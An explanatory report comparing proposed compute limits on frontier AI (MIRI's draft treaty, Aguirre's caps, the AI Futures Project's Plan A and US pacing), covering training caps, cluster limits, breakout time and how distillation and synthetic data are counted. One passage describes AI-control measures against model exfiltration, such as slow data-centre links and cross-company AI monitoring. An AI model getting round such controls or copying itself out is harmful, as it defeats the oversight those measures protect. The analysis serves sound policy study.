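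The same group has suggested limits that one country could adopt alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The paper offers several options and describes them as promising for an international agreement too.

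The simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A less drastic option is a use-share limit, which would require each company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research. That leaves at most 5% for developing more capable models. The company would have to publish nearly all the results and code from its safety share, so if it secretly used that share to improve its models, it would be paying for research that its competitors could copy. The safety requirement would start lower, at perhaps 5%, until auditors had seen how well publication worked.

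Under a use-share limit, a developer that doubles its chips also doubles its 5% allowance, so the rule slows AI development only relative to the total stock of chips.

Another option would let companies use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. The compute shares are a substitute that auditors can measure more easily.

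### The limits side by side

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | AI Futures Project, Plan A | AI Futures Project, US pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Prevent superintelligence | Delay superintelligence to 2040 | Slow frontier development, starting in one country |
| Limit on training | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^27 FLOP | Capability ceiling that rises over time | About 5% of compute left for building better models |
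| Oversight below the limit | Approval from 10^22 FLOP | Registration from 10^25 FLOP | Mutual audits of data centres | Auditors inside companies |
| Limit on running AI | No fixed cap | 10^20 FLOP/s per system | Worldwide caps by level of privacy | At least 70% of compute for outside customers |
| Clusters | Declared facilities above 16 H100-equivalents | Remote permission from 10^18 FLOP/s | Nearly all chips in audited data centres | No limit |
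| Total chips | Register, with optional limit on yearly production | No limit | Joint control of new supply; no national maximum | No limit |
| Exemptions | Existing models; approved uses such as medicine and vehicles | None listed for the caps | Small allowance for fully private use | Some safety code may stay unpublished |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

MIRI acknowledges that its limit is below the compute of many models that people already use without catastrophe. Its researchers write in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that they do not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. But nobody knows where the danger begins, so they compare the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens the researchers' case for caution but also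 means the ban would give up more.

They also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, during which better algorithms would make a training run of 10^24 FLOP more productive. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and think the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, better algorithms would take a little over six years to make up the thousandfold difference between MIRI's limit and Aguirre's.

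The draft depends on a cluster limit so low that Scher and colleagues doubt it could be reliably enforced. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only around a million dollars, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than one of 100,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 anyway, partly because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

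Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than any developer had used for a model at the time, and says that a different number might be better. The caps would affect only a few companies, which makes them much easier to introduce. But they would prevent superintelligence only if it takes more than 10^27 FLOP to build, and Aguirre has no better way of knowing whether it does than MIRI has. He also acknowledges that algorithms may improve so much that a compute limit soon stops being useful.

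Plan A raises its ceiling because its authors do not expect the deal to last. *Introducing Plan A* points to the expiry of New START and to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving until a small hidden group could train something dangerous. The plan is therefore to use the years of cooperation to build AI that can help with safety research.

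MIRI's researchers consider this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do such research might not solve the problem quickly, and people might have no good reason to trust their answers. Plan A's response is to keep the systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and to have AI from other companies monitor their work. The choice between a strict limit and a rising one depends largely on whether these precautions would work, and nobody has tested them on systems that capable.

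The two proposals also tolerate very different amounts of cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Public sources reveal far fewer, so the estimate relies heavily on sales records and government powers. If 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips stayed hidden, the remaining 300,000 or so could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run within weeks, provided they were as fast as H100s and worked together.

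The group calculates that a country with that share of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Since a single large run would take much less time, the group must be assuming that a hidden project also needs a great deal of experimentation. In its draft, MIRI aims to leave no unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, because it worries about the absolute number of hidden chips and not their share of the total.

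### Political objections

All these plans require the United States and China to accept limits on an industry that both consider vital. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, but offer little evidence that it will.

The AI Futures Project thinks China would welcome a deal because it is behind, and rules that apply equally to both sides would give it a tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this. The American lead in AI models is only about eight months, and China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may not believe they are losing. A Plan A author replied that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States might become the more eager of the two. That is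 plausible, but a deal needs both countries to want it at the same time.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual one. The first point counts against a simple freeze on each country's current chip holdings, which would preserve the American lead.

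Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American experts want to ban it, so the two presidents argue and bargain until they agree to a ban. The critic thinks few governments would sign a treaty on those terms, especially since it would enable each side to destroy the other's AI data centres if it accepted losing its own. Experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country that depended less on AI chips might also see an advantage in destroying everyone's. The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to include, and that research transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even without more structure.

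MIRI's draft has a procedure for changing thresholds, but it could easily produce deadlock. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto approval. The veto protects both countries from limits they dislike, but it also lets either one keep a limit in place after better algorithms have made it too high.

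The other main objection is surveillance. Plan A would ban new advanced models that people could download and run privately, and governments could read most of what people ask AI systems. The critic points out that nothing would stop the two governments from keeping the monitoring and dropping the privacy guarantees. The plan's author answered that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without the ban.

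Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about authoritarianism. They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. Aguirre's scheme would collect less information, because the chips would report how much computing they do without revealing the data or the model. He still concedes that it looks a lot like nationalising computing power.

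MIRI and the AI Futures Project both reply by comparing the treaty with a future they consider worse. Their replies will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it would have to accept a definite loss of privacy in return for protection from an uncertain danger.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require. Neither the AI safety channel of September 2026 nor the November understanding on military decisions limits chips, clusters or training runs.

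Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits as political support grew, so a safety channel could be a first stage. The AI Futures Project thinks it may be better to start with American regulation. Slower progress in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill or steal. The United States could then tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones, or relax them if China sped up.

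## How the three limits constrain one another

The total FLOP of a training run is the product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

A run cap limits the total compute used in a training run, while cluster limits and stock ceilings restrict only the number and speed of the chips. A developer with fewer chips can therefore reach the same total by training for longer.

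An H100-equivalent is defined by speed on 16-bit numbers, but some developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each H100 would then perform about 989 trillion useful operations per second, the same as its full 16-bit speed.

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. A developer can rent 16 chips for two years or 1,000 chips for twelve days, and either option costs roughly a million dollars at 2025 prices. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate of $7 million to $10 million for 10^25 FLOP by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

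The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each compute threshold. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for their own two thresholds, and the last column applies the same assumptions to Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 32,000 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
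| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

### Cluster limits and run caps

A cluster limit can support a run cap by making a prohibited run impractically slow. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the largest undeclared cluster would need two years to reach the cap. MIRI points out that a run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it.

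The two-year figure assumes that the chips run at half of full speed. At full speed the same chips would need one year, and at a third of full speed they would need three. The time also depends on how many bits are used for each number in training. Under the draft, an 8-bit operation counts towards the run cap as a full FLOP, but a chip's rating in H100-equivalents is the same whether it works on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Chips that can train with 4-bit numbers could halve the time again, although 4-bit training is harder.

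The cluster limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer needs approval. Sixteen chips can reach it in about a week. Lowering the cluster limit would not solve this, since a single H100 could reach the threshold in 117 days. Inspectors have no routine way of finding out whether the owner of a small cluster has trained a model between the two thresholds without approval.

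Under Aguirre's figures, a cluster would need remote permission to run faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, and developers would have to register a training run that reaches 10^25 FLOP. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days, so the two thresholds roughly correspond, as Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* explains. The same cluster would need about 32 years to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP, and its chips would wear out long before then.

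The same chapter equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the comparison works only if the B200s use much shorter number formats. A cluster limit in FLOP/s needs to specify the number format, or owners will disagree about which clusters it covers.

Aguirre's other speed limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, applies to running an AI system, not to the cluster that trains it. It still interacts with the cap on total compute, because the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human count all the computation behind an AI's output, including its training. If a system keeps building on its own earlier outputs, the total keeps growing until a person makes a significant change to what goes in. The two caps together therefore limit how long such a system can run. If its training took half the allowance, it could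 run at the speed limit for about 58 days before it reached 10^27 FLOP.

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP/s for data centres. Harned notes that the second threshold applied to single data centres with networking of 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a data centre at that threshold could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days. One a tenth as fast could do it in about four months, and the company would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The cluster threshold therefore gave quite incomplete warning of who could train such a model.

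### Chip stocks and the number of runs

Under the same assumptions, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents in one declared facility could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, or about 3,100 such runs in a year.

Three hours is an idealised figure, because each training step depends on the one before and a fairly small model cannot keep 100,000 chips busy. But the owner could divide the chips into 100 groups of 1,000 and train 100 models at once, each taking twelve days. The yearly total would still be about 3,100.

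Dividing the 100,000 chips into clusters of 16 would not change the total amount of training. There would be 6,250 clusters, each finishing a run every two years. A cluster limit delays the first model, but the total falls only if there are fewer chips or they run for less time.

A stock ceiling cannot easily replace a run cap. To make sure a country could not reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, the ceiling would have to be about 32 H100-equivalents. For 10^27 FLOP, it would be about 32,000, which many companies would exceed on their own. Ceilings that low are not realistic, because the world has some 20 million frontier chips and people use most of them for work that no proposal would ban.

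Enforcing the run cap in a large facility therefore depends on monitoring what the chips are doing, because the hardware could complete a prohibited run within hours. The draft treaty allows inspectors to use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so slow connections would restore a kind of cluster limit inside the building.

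The stock also determines how much work the inspectors have. If this facility did 3,100 runs a year just below the cap, inspectors would have to review the code for more than eight runs a day and approve them. If the owner instead kept each run just below 10^22 FLOP, none would need approval, and the chips could complete about 310,000 a year. Developers could use that many small runs to test better training methods, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as compute.

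### Breakout time

If a country abandons the agreement, monitoring can reveal what it is doing but may not stop it. Other countries then have only the breakout time to respond, which is how long the country needs to complete a prohibited run with the chips it has. Breakout time is the size of the run divided by the combined useful speed of the chips, so doubling the number of chips halves it, as long as they can work together efficiently.

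Few diplomatic procedures are fast enough to stop a training run before it finishes. Under the draft treaty, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then calls for a special inspection, which the United States and China must both approve, the country has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the country had to acknowledge the complaint. With 1,000, the run would take twelve days, so inspectors could arrive a few days before it finished if no one delayed.

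A country that formally withdraws must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters before it leaves. This gives other countries plenty of time to respond, but a government planning a breakout has no reason to follow the procedure.

However, a run just over the cap may not be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit well below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a country might need a much larger run to gain anything from breaking out. If the dangerous level were 10^27 FLOP, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about four months to reach it, and a million would need twelve days. Lowering the cap means a country starts further from the dangerous level and has to break the rules earlier, but it does not slow that run.

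Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" for the whole period until someone builds superintelligence, which would probably include experiments and failed attempts as well as one large run. The time for a single run is easier to calculate and is a more cautious figure for planning.

The surest way to lengthen that time is to have fewer chips. If countries destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues considered this but did not think the extra time was clearly worth losing every benefit of existing AI. They also mention two measures that the draft does not require: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and moving data centres to third countries that could seize them.

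They are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to intervene would be enough. For the largest facilities, though, intervention would have to begin within hours of the first sign of trouble. That seems to require either equipment that switches the chips off automatically or governments that have decided in advance how to respond.

### Limits that never bind

A limit binds when it stops someone from doing more, and it is slack when another limit always stops them first. Neither of START's two sublimits on heavy missiles was slack, because a full force reached both at once. Every compute proposal that sets more than one number has at least one limit that is slack in some situation.

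In the draft treaty, which limit restricts a developer depends on where the chips are. The cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run hardly matters to a law-abiding owner of 16 undeclared chips, because reaching it would take two years and few developers would wait that long for a model. Inside a declared facility, the 16-chip limit no longer applies and monitored clusters can be any size, so only the run cap restricts developers. Each limit therefore covers a gap left by the other, but the two almost never restrict the same developer at once.

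The treaty's limit on memory adds nothing for H100s, because 16 of them reach both that limit and the one on computing speed. The memory limit is stricter for chips with more memory relative to their speed. If a chip were as fast as an H100 but had twice the memory, an owner could keep only eight outside a declared facility.

Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP does not constrain any cluster slow enough to run without remote permission, because such a cluster would take more than 30 years to reach it. For faster clusters, the cap is the only fixed limit on training. The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running AI does not constrain anyone with fewer than about 100,000 H100s, unless their chips compute with lower-precision numbers.

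*A Narrow Path* has a clearer example. Koopmanschap and Barten list its strict limits as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for processing speed. A developer training at the maximum speed would need more than three years to reach the training cap. A 100-day run, which is closer to the length of an ordinary large run, would use under 9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap. The speed limit is therefore the stricter of the two, although someone who read only the training cap would think the plan as permissive as Aguirre's.

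The plan's licensing thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s, are in the same proportion. ControlAI would require cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s, to get a licence, track their hardware and check who their customers are. A data centre just below that speed would need over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so almost anyone planning a run that large would have to use a licensed one.

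The AI Futures Project's use-share limit has no explicit run cap, but it effectively limits the size of training runs. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If it may use only 5% for building better models, it has about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year for all its training and experiments. Adding Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would make no difference to this company, because a run that large would take more than six years of its allowance. The cap would start to matter for a company with about 640,000 H100-equivalents that used its whole yearly allowance on a single model.

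The real allowance may be somewhat larger, because the AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that safety research also improves a company's models, by as much as another 5% of its compute would. In Plan A, the largest worldwide cap on AI services, 100 billion H100-equivalents, does not constrain anyone.

Koopmanschap and Barten also include the Pause Button proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. It sets a cap of 10^25 FLOP but no speed threshold. The cap always binds, but 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed it in 28 hours, and there is no cluster threshold to identify the sites that need the closest watching.

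Slack limits can be useful as a backup. If a developer secretly connected several clusters, or if governments later raised a speed limit, a run cap that had never mattered might become the only limit preventing a larger training run. But slack limits also make an agreement look stricter than it is, and negotiators may spend months arguing over them with no practical effect.

### Is 16 chips too strict?

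One critic of the draft treaty argued that its cluster limit of 16 H100s was far lower than necessary. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take about 1,980 years to complete such a run, and they would not have enough memory for so large a model. The critic suggested a limit at which a cluster would need about 50 years to match a frontier model, even if better algorithms had made training ten times more efficient, which works out to 64 H100s.

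The treaty's authors replied that the difference comes mostly from the run cap. They want to prevent undeclared runs of 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and 64 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about six months. They also thought the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the critic's times, from 50 years to 25 for 64 chips.

Both calculations are correct. If 10^24 FLOP is the right cap, six months is too short, because a patient developer could wait that long, but if models trained with hundreds of times as much compute are safe, a limit of 16 chips burdens the owners of small clusters for very little benefit. The critic's best evidence is that people have used such models without disaster, but this does not show what a developer could do with the same compute and better methods. Scher and colleagues would even consider lowering the limit to eight chips, which would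 double the time to four years.

Hidden clusters weaken the case for either number, and small ones are very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size, so satellites can spot it. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for recognising data centres in satellite images, it found every one above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all the smaller ones.

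At those sizes, the two-year delay disappears. The chips in the container would reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, and the facility with 1,000 chips would need only twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips may be unaccounted for worldwide. If one owner had them all in a single cluster and they were as fast as H100s, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in twelve days. So many chips would be very hard to hide in one place, but developers may be able to train a model across many smaller sites.

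Scher and colleagues seem to have planned the search with these times in mind. They aim to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth day, 100 by the hundredth day and 16 in the second year. Except for the largest clusters, each deadline is roughly when a cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP started on the day the treaty came into force. The treaty text is stricter and sets a single deadline of 120 days.

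Governments would have to find the clusters of 100 quickly, because their owners could complete three prohibited runs within a year. Raising the limit from 16 to 64 would spare some small owners from registering, but it would hardly help the search, since a cluster of 64 is almost as easy to hide as one of 16.

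## Where one training run ends: fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data

Finding hidden clusters helps enforce a cap on training runs only if everyone agrees on what counts as one run, and few models come from a single unbroken calculation. Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training and can resume from one a month later. They also average the parameters of several models, or train a weaker model on text written by a stronger one. If the cap covers only the last calculation in such a chain, a developer can move most of the computation into the earlier ones.

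### Three definitions

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. That includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. Any run after pre-training is subject to the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. The definition does not mention the computation that produced the training data.

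The European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on how to count compute towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An explanatory passage in the Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. The guidelines list exceptions, such as failed experiments. They are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They will affect a growing number of companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

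Aguirre's definition, in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, is the broadest. It traces a model's output back through a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. The graph includes the model's training, the preparation of its data and the training of any other model that supplied some of the data. If that other model also learned from an AI, the graph includes that AI's training too. The tracing stops where a person significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe it had no influence.

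The table compares how the three treat computation outside a single run.

| Computation | Scher and colleagues | European Commission | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning of one model | Each run separately | Added up, if one company does it | Added up |
| Training several models, then merging them | Each run separately | Added up | Added up |
| Trial runs that the developer discards | Each run separately | Not counted | Not counted, if a person discarded them |
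| Training another model that teaches this one | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Not counted | Counted, unless the data is public | Counted |
| Generating text during reinforcement learning | Probably counted | Counted | Counted |

### Repeated fine-tuning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model ten times, starting each run from the previous result and using 9 × 10^22 FLOP per run. Together, the ten runs use nine times the draft treaty's post-training cap, and the final model could be much the same as one produced by a single long run. But each run is legal by itself, and the definition includes no rule for adding them up.

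Inspectors would at least know about these ten runs, because each needs approval. Runs just below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so a hundred of them could use almost 10^24 FLOP without outside review. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds, and that restriction might cover splitting up training this way. A rule that added up all compute used to train the same parameters would be clearer.

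The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model, from the start of the large pre-training run, as part of one model's life, and the developer has to keep tracking total compute even after release. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate that model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

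The Commission made this limit relative because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. But several companies could take turns, each staying below the one-third limit. That may be tolerable in a law about documentation and risk assessment, but under a prohibition it would let allied companies jointly build a model that none of them could build alone. Aguirre's method avoids this problem because it keeps a running total of compute for each model, regardless of who does the training.

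A fixed cap on post-training has the opposite weakness, because it is very strict for large models. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. That was only about 1% of the model's pre-training compute, but more than three times what the draft treaty would allow.

### Merged models and discarded trials

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one, often by averaging them. Nearly all the compute goes into training the models beforehand. Some developers routinely average checkpoints from one run, which adds no training. Others combine models trained on different data to give one model several specialities. The merged model's abilities generally grow by much less than would be expected from the added compute.

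Under the draft treaty, a developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and merge them without any single run exceeding the cap. The European Commission and Aguirre would both count about 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the merged model. If the ten models had started from a common ancestor, Erben and colleagues would count the ancestor's training once and add each model's separate training. Aguirre's graph seems to give the same answer, since a shared computation appears in it only once.

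Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer joins existing models into a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of its parts for each piece of text. For ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each, they would record the largest single contribution, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the sum of 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, but say they had seen no evidence of it. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because no law prohibited large runs in 2025, so developers had little reason to hide compute.

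Before a large run, developers train smaller models to compare methods, then discard most of them. A better method found this way can make every later run more productive, so the gain may be large even though the discarded models' parameters aren't kept. The Commission does not count compute that helps only through lessons people learned from it. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded trials, which they regard as contributing to the field in general.

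Aguirre's exception applies only when a person decides which trials to discard. If software compares a thousand versions and keeps the best, the discarded versions have influenced the result without a person's involvement, so on a strict reading they count as part of the training run. The draft treaty similarly counts large automated searches for the best training settings as training runs. Whether a person or software selects the trials will matter more as developers leave the choice of experiments to AI.

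*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's cost and compute, including discarded branches. It criticises an industry forum for recommending that developers leave those branches out. It would exempt only work done purely to reduce risks to society, and models and data that were already openly available.

Counting all of a developer's compute, including failed attempts and experiments, makes a run cap harder to evade. But it suits a run cap poorly, because a developer whose first three attempts failed would have a much weaker model than you would expect from its total compute. A use-share limit restricts experiments more directly, because the developer must fit both its trials and its final run within the same share of chip-hours.

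### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student may train on text the teacher has written, which is a form of synthetic data, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Either way, compute is used to train the teacher, run it to produce the data, and train the student. Training a model on human writing requires only the last of these.

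The student model can improve a lot with very little computation of its own. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues that used GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model one-tenth that size reached 63%. Previously, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%.

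These results come from one narrow test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects. Erben and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Hsiao and Dutta, which suggests that reasoning improves on a wider range of tests from about 1.6 billion parameters, still less than one two-hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

AllenAI built Tülu 405B on Llama. Its developers collected answers to the same questions from several models, had another capable model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better answer in each pair. Erben and colleagues estimate that this training step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. Tülu's overall test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2, a modest gain. The estimate excludes the compute that went into the models that wrote and graded the answers, so a student model's total may include little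 of the compute it depended on.

A run cap needs a rule for how much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's total. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate the data, including samples the developer rejects, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

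The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A company could exploit this by publishing data its own model had generated, training a new model on it and leaving out the compute used to generate it. Some companies would be discouraged because rivals could use the same data, but two laboratories working together might not mind.

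Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic text, even private text, because anyone can store, sell and reuse such text like a collection of human writing. They would include it for data that is useful only for the model in training. When a teacher model supplies probabilities tailored to one student, for example, they would count the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. They also want companies that generate their own synthetic data to be treated the same as companies that buy it.

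### Text generated during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training data. A language model may attempt a problem many times, and a program or another model then scores the attempts. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than updating the parameters.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11. An inspector who counted only the training would have recorded about 0.2% of the total. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go system, including those trained on human games. Self-generated data can therefore make a model better than any it could have copied, at least where fixed rules decide who has won.

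All three definitions probably include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a whole among their training runs, although they don't specifically mention the generated text. The European Commission includes the attempts but leaves out the training of reward models, the separate models that score them. Aguirre's graph includes that training too, since a different reward model would have produced a different result.

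Developers publish little about how they divide their compute. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of leading reasoning models to have shared details. They cite an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went into post-training to improve its reasoning, and say they would not have expected so large a share a year earlier. One model is not enough to establish a trend, and the percentage also depends on the size of the pre-training run.

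The absolute amount of compute matters more for a cap. If R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, post-training would have accounted for roughly 8 × 10^23, or eight times the draft treaty's separate limit on post-training. That limit would have prevented this stage even if R1's pre-training had been legal, but only if it covered the compute used to generate the model's attempts. A developer who reported just the parameter updates might appear to be well within the limit.

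### One small model, three totals

An example shows how much the definitions can differ. The student is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The European Commission uses a model of this size to illustrate its calculations. In this example, the teacher is Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it writes all of the student's training data.

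A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes two. Training the student therefore takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the data takes 2 × 405 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 36 times as much.

| Computation | FLOP | Scher and colleagues | European Commission, private data | Keep the Future Human |
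|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.5 × 10^22 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing the data | 2.7 × 10^24 | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| **Total** | | **7.5 × 10^22** | **2.7 × 10^24** | **4.1 × 10^25** |

Aguirre's total is more than 500 times that of Scher and colleagues, but the student is within the limits of both proposals. The draft treaty would require approval because the run is above 10^22 FLOP. Aguirre's scheme would require registration, but the student would use only about 4% of his cap of 10^27 FLOP. If negotiators took a limit from one proposal and a counting rule from the other, they would change what the limit allows. For example, under Aguirre's counting method and the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same student would be at about 40 times the limit.

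The European total depends on how the developer handles the data. If the developer published the data, the total would fall to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If it kept the data private and used only one in ten of the teacher's samples, generating the data would take about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Even then, a model this small might avoid the extra duties. They apply only to general-purpose models, and the Commission's usual test for those is a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so the student would fall below the threshold. Because the test is only indicative, a developer or regulator could still point to the model's actual abilities.

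The example also shows how distillation can weaken a cluster limit. Sixteen H100s could train the student in about 55 days, under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their training-time estimates. A declared facility could openly do the much larger job of generating the data, as ordinary use of an existing model. Once the data exists, training each further student takes only another 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

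### Teachers that predate the agreement

Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much training compute as the draft treaty would allow, but anyone can already download its parameters. The lower cap on post-training would limit only further training of the model itself.

That cap does not apply when a developer uses an old model (the teacher) to train a new one (the student), because the teacher's parameters never change. The developer may use up to 10^24 FLOP to pre-train the student, ten times the limit for modifying the teacher. The treaty would therefore give developers some reason to replace old models with new students, although a student that only imitates its teacher may not become much more capable than it.

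Inspectors would have some control over this. They could examine the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the treaty's list of approved training methods also covers ways of generating data. They could refuse to approve a student model that learned from a particularly capable model. But they would decide this case by case, and the run cap would still apply to the student as if it had learned from human writing.

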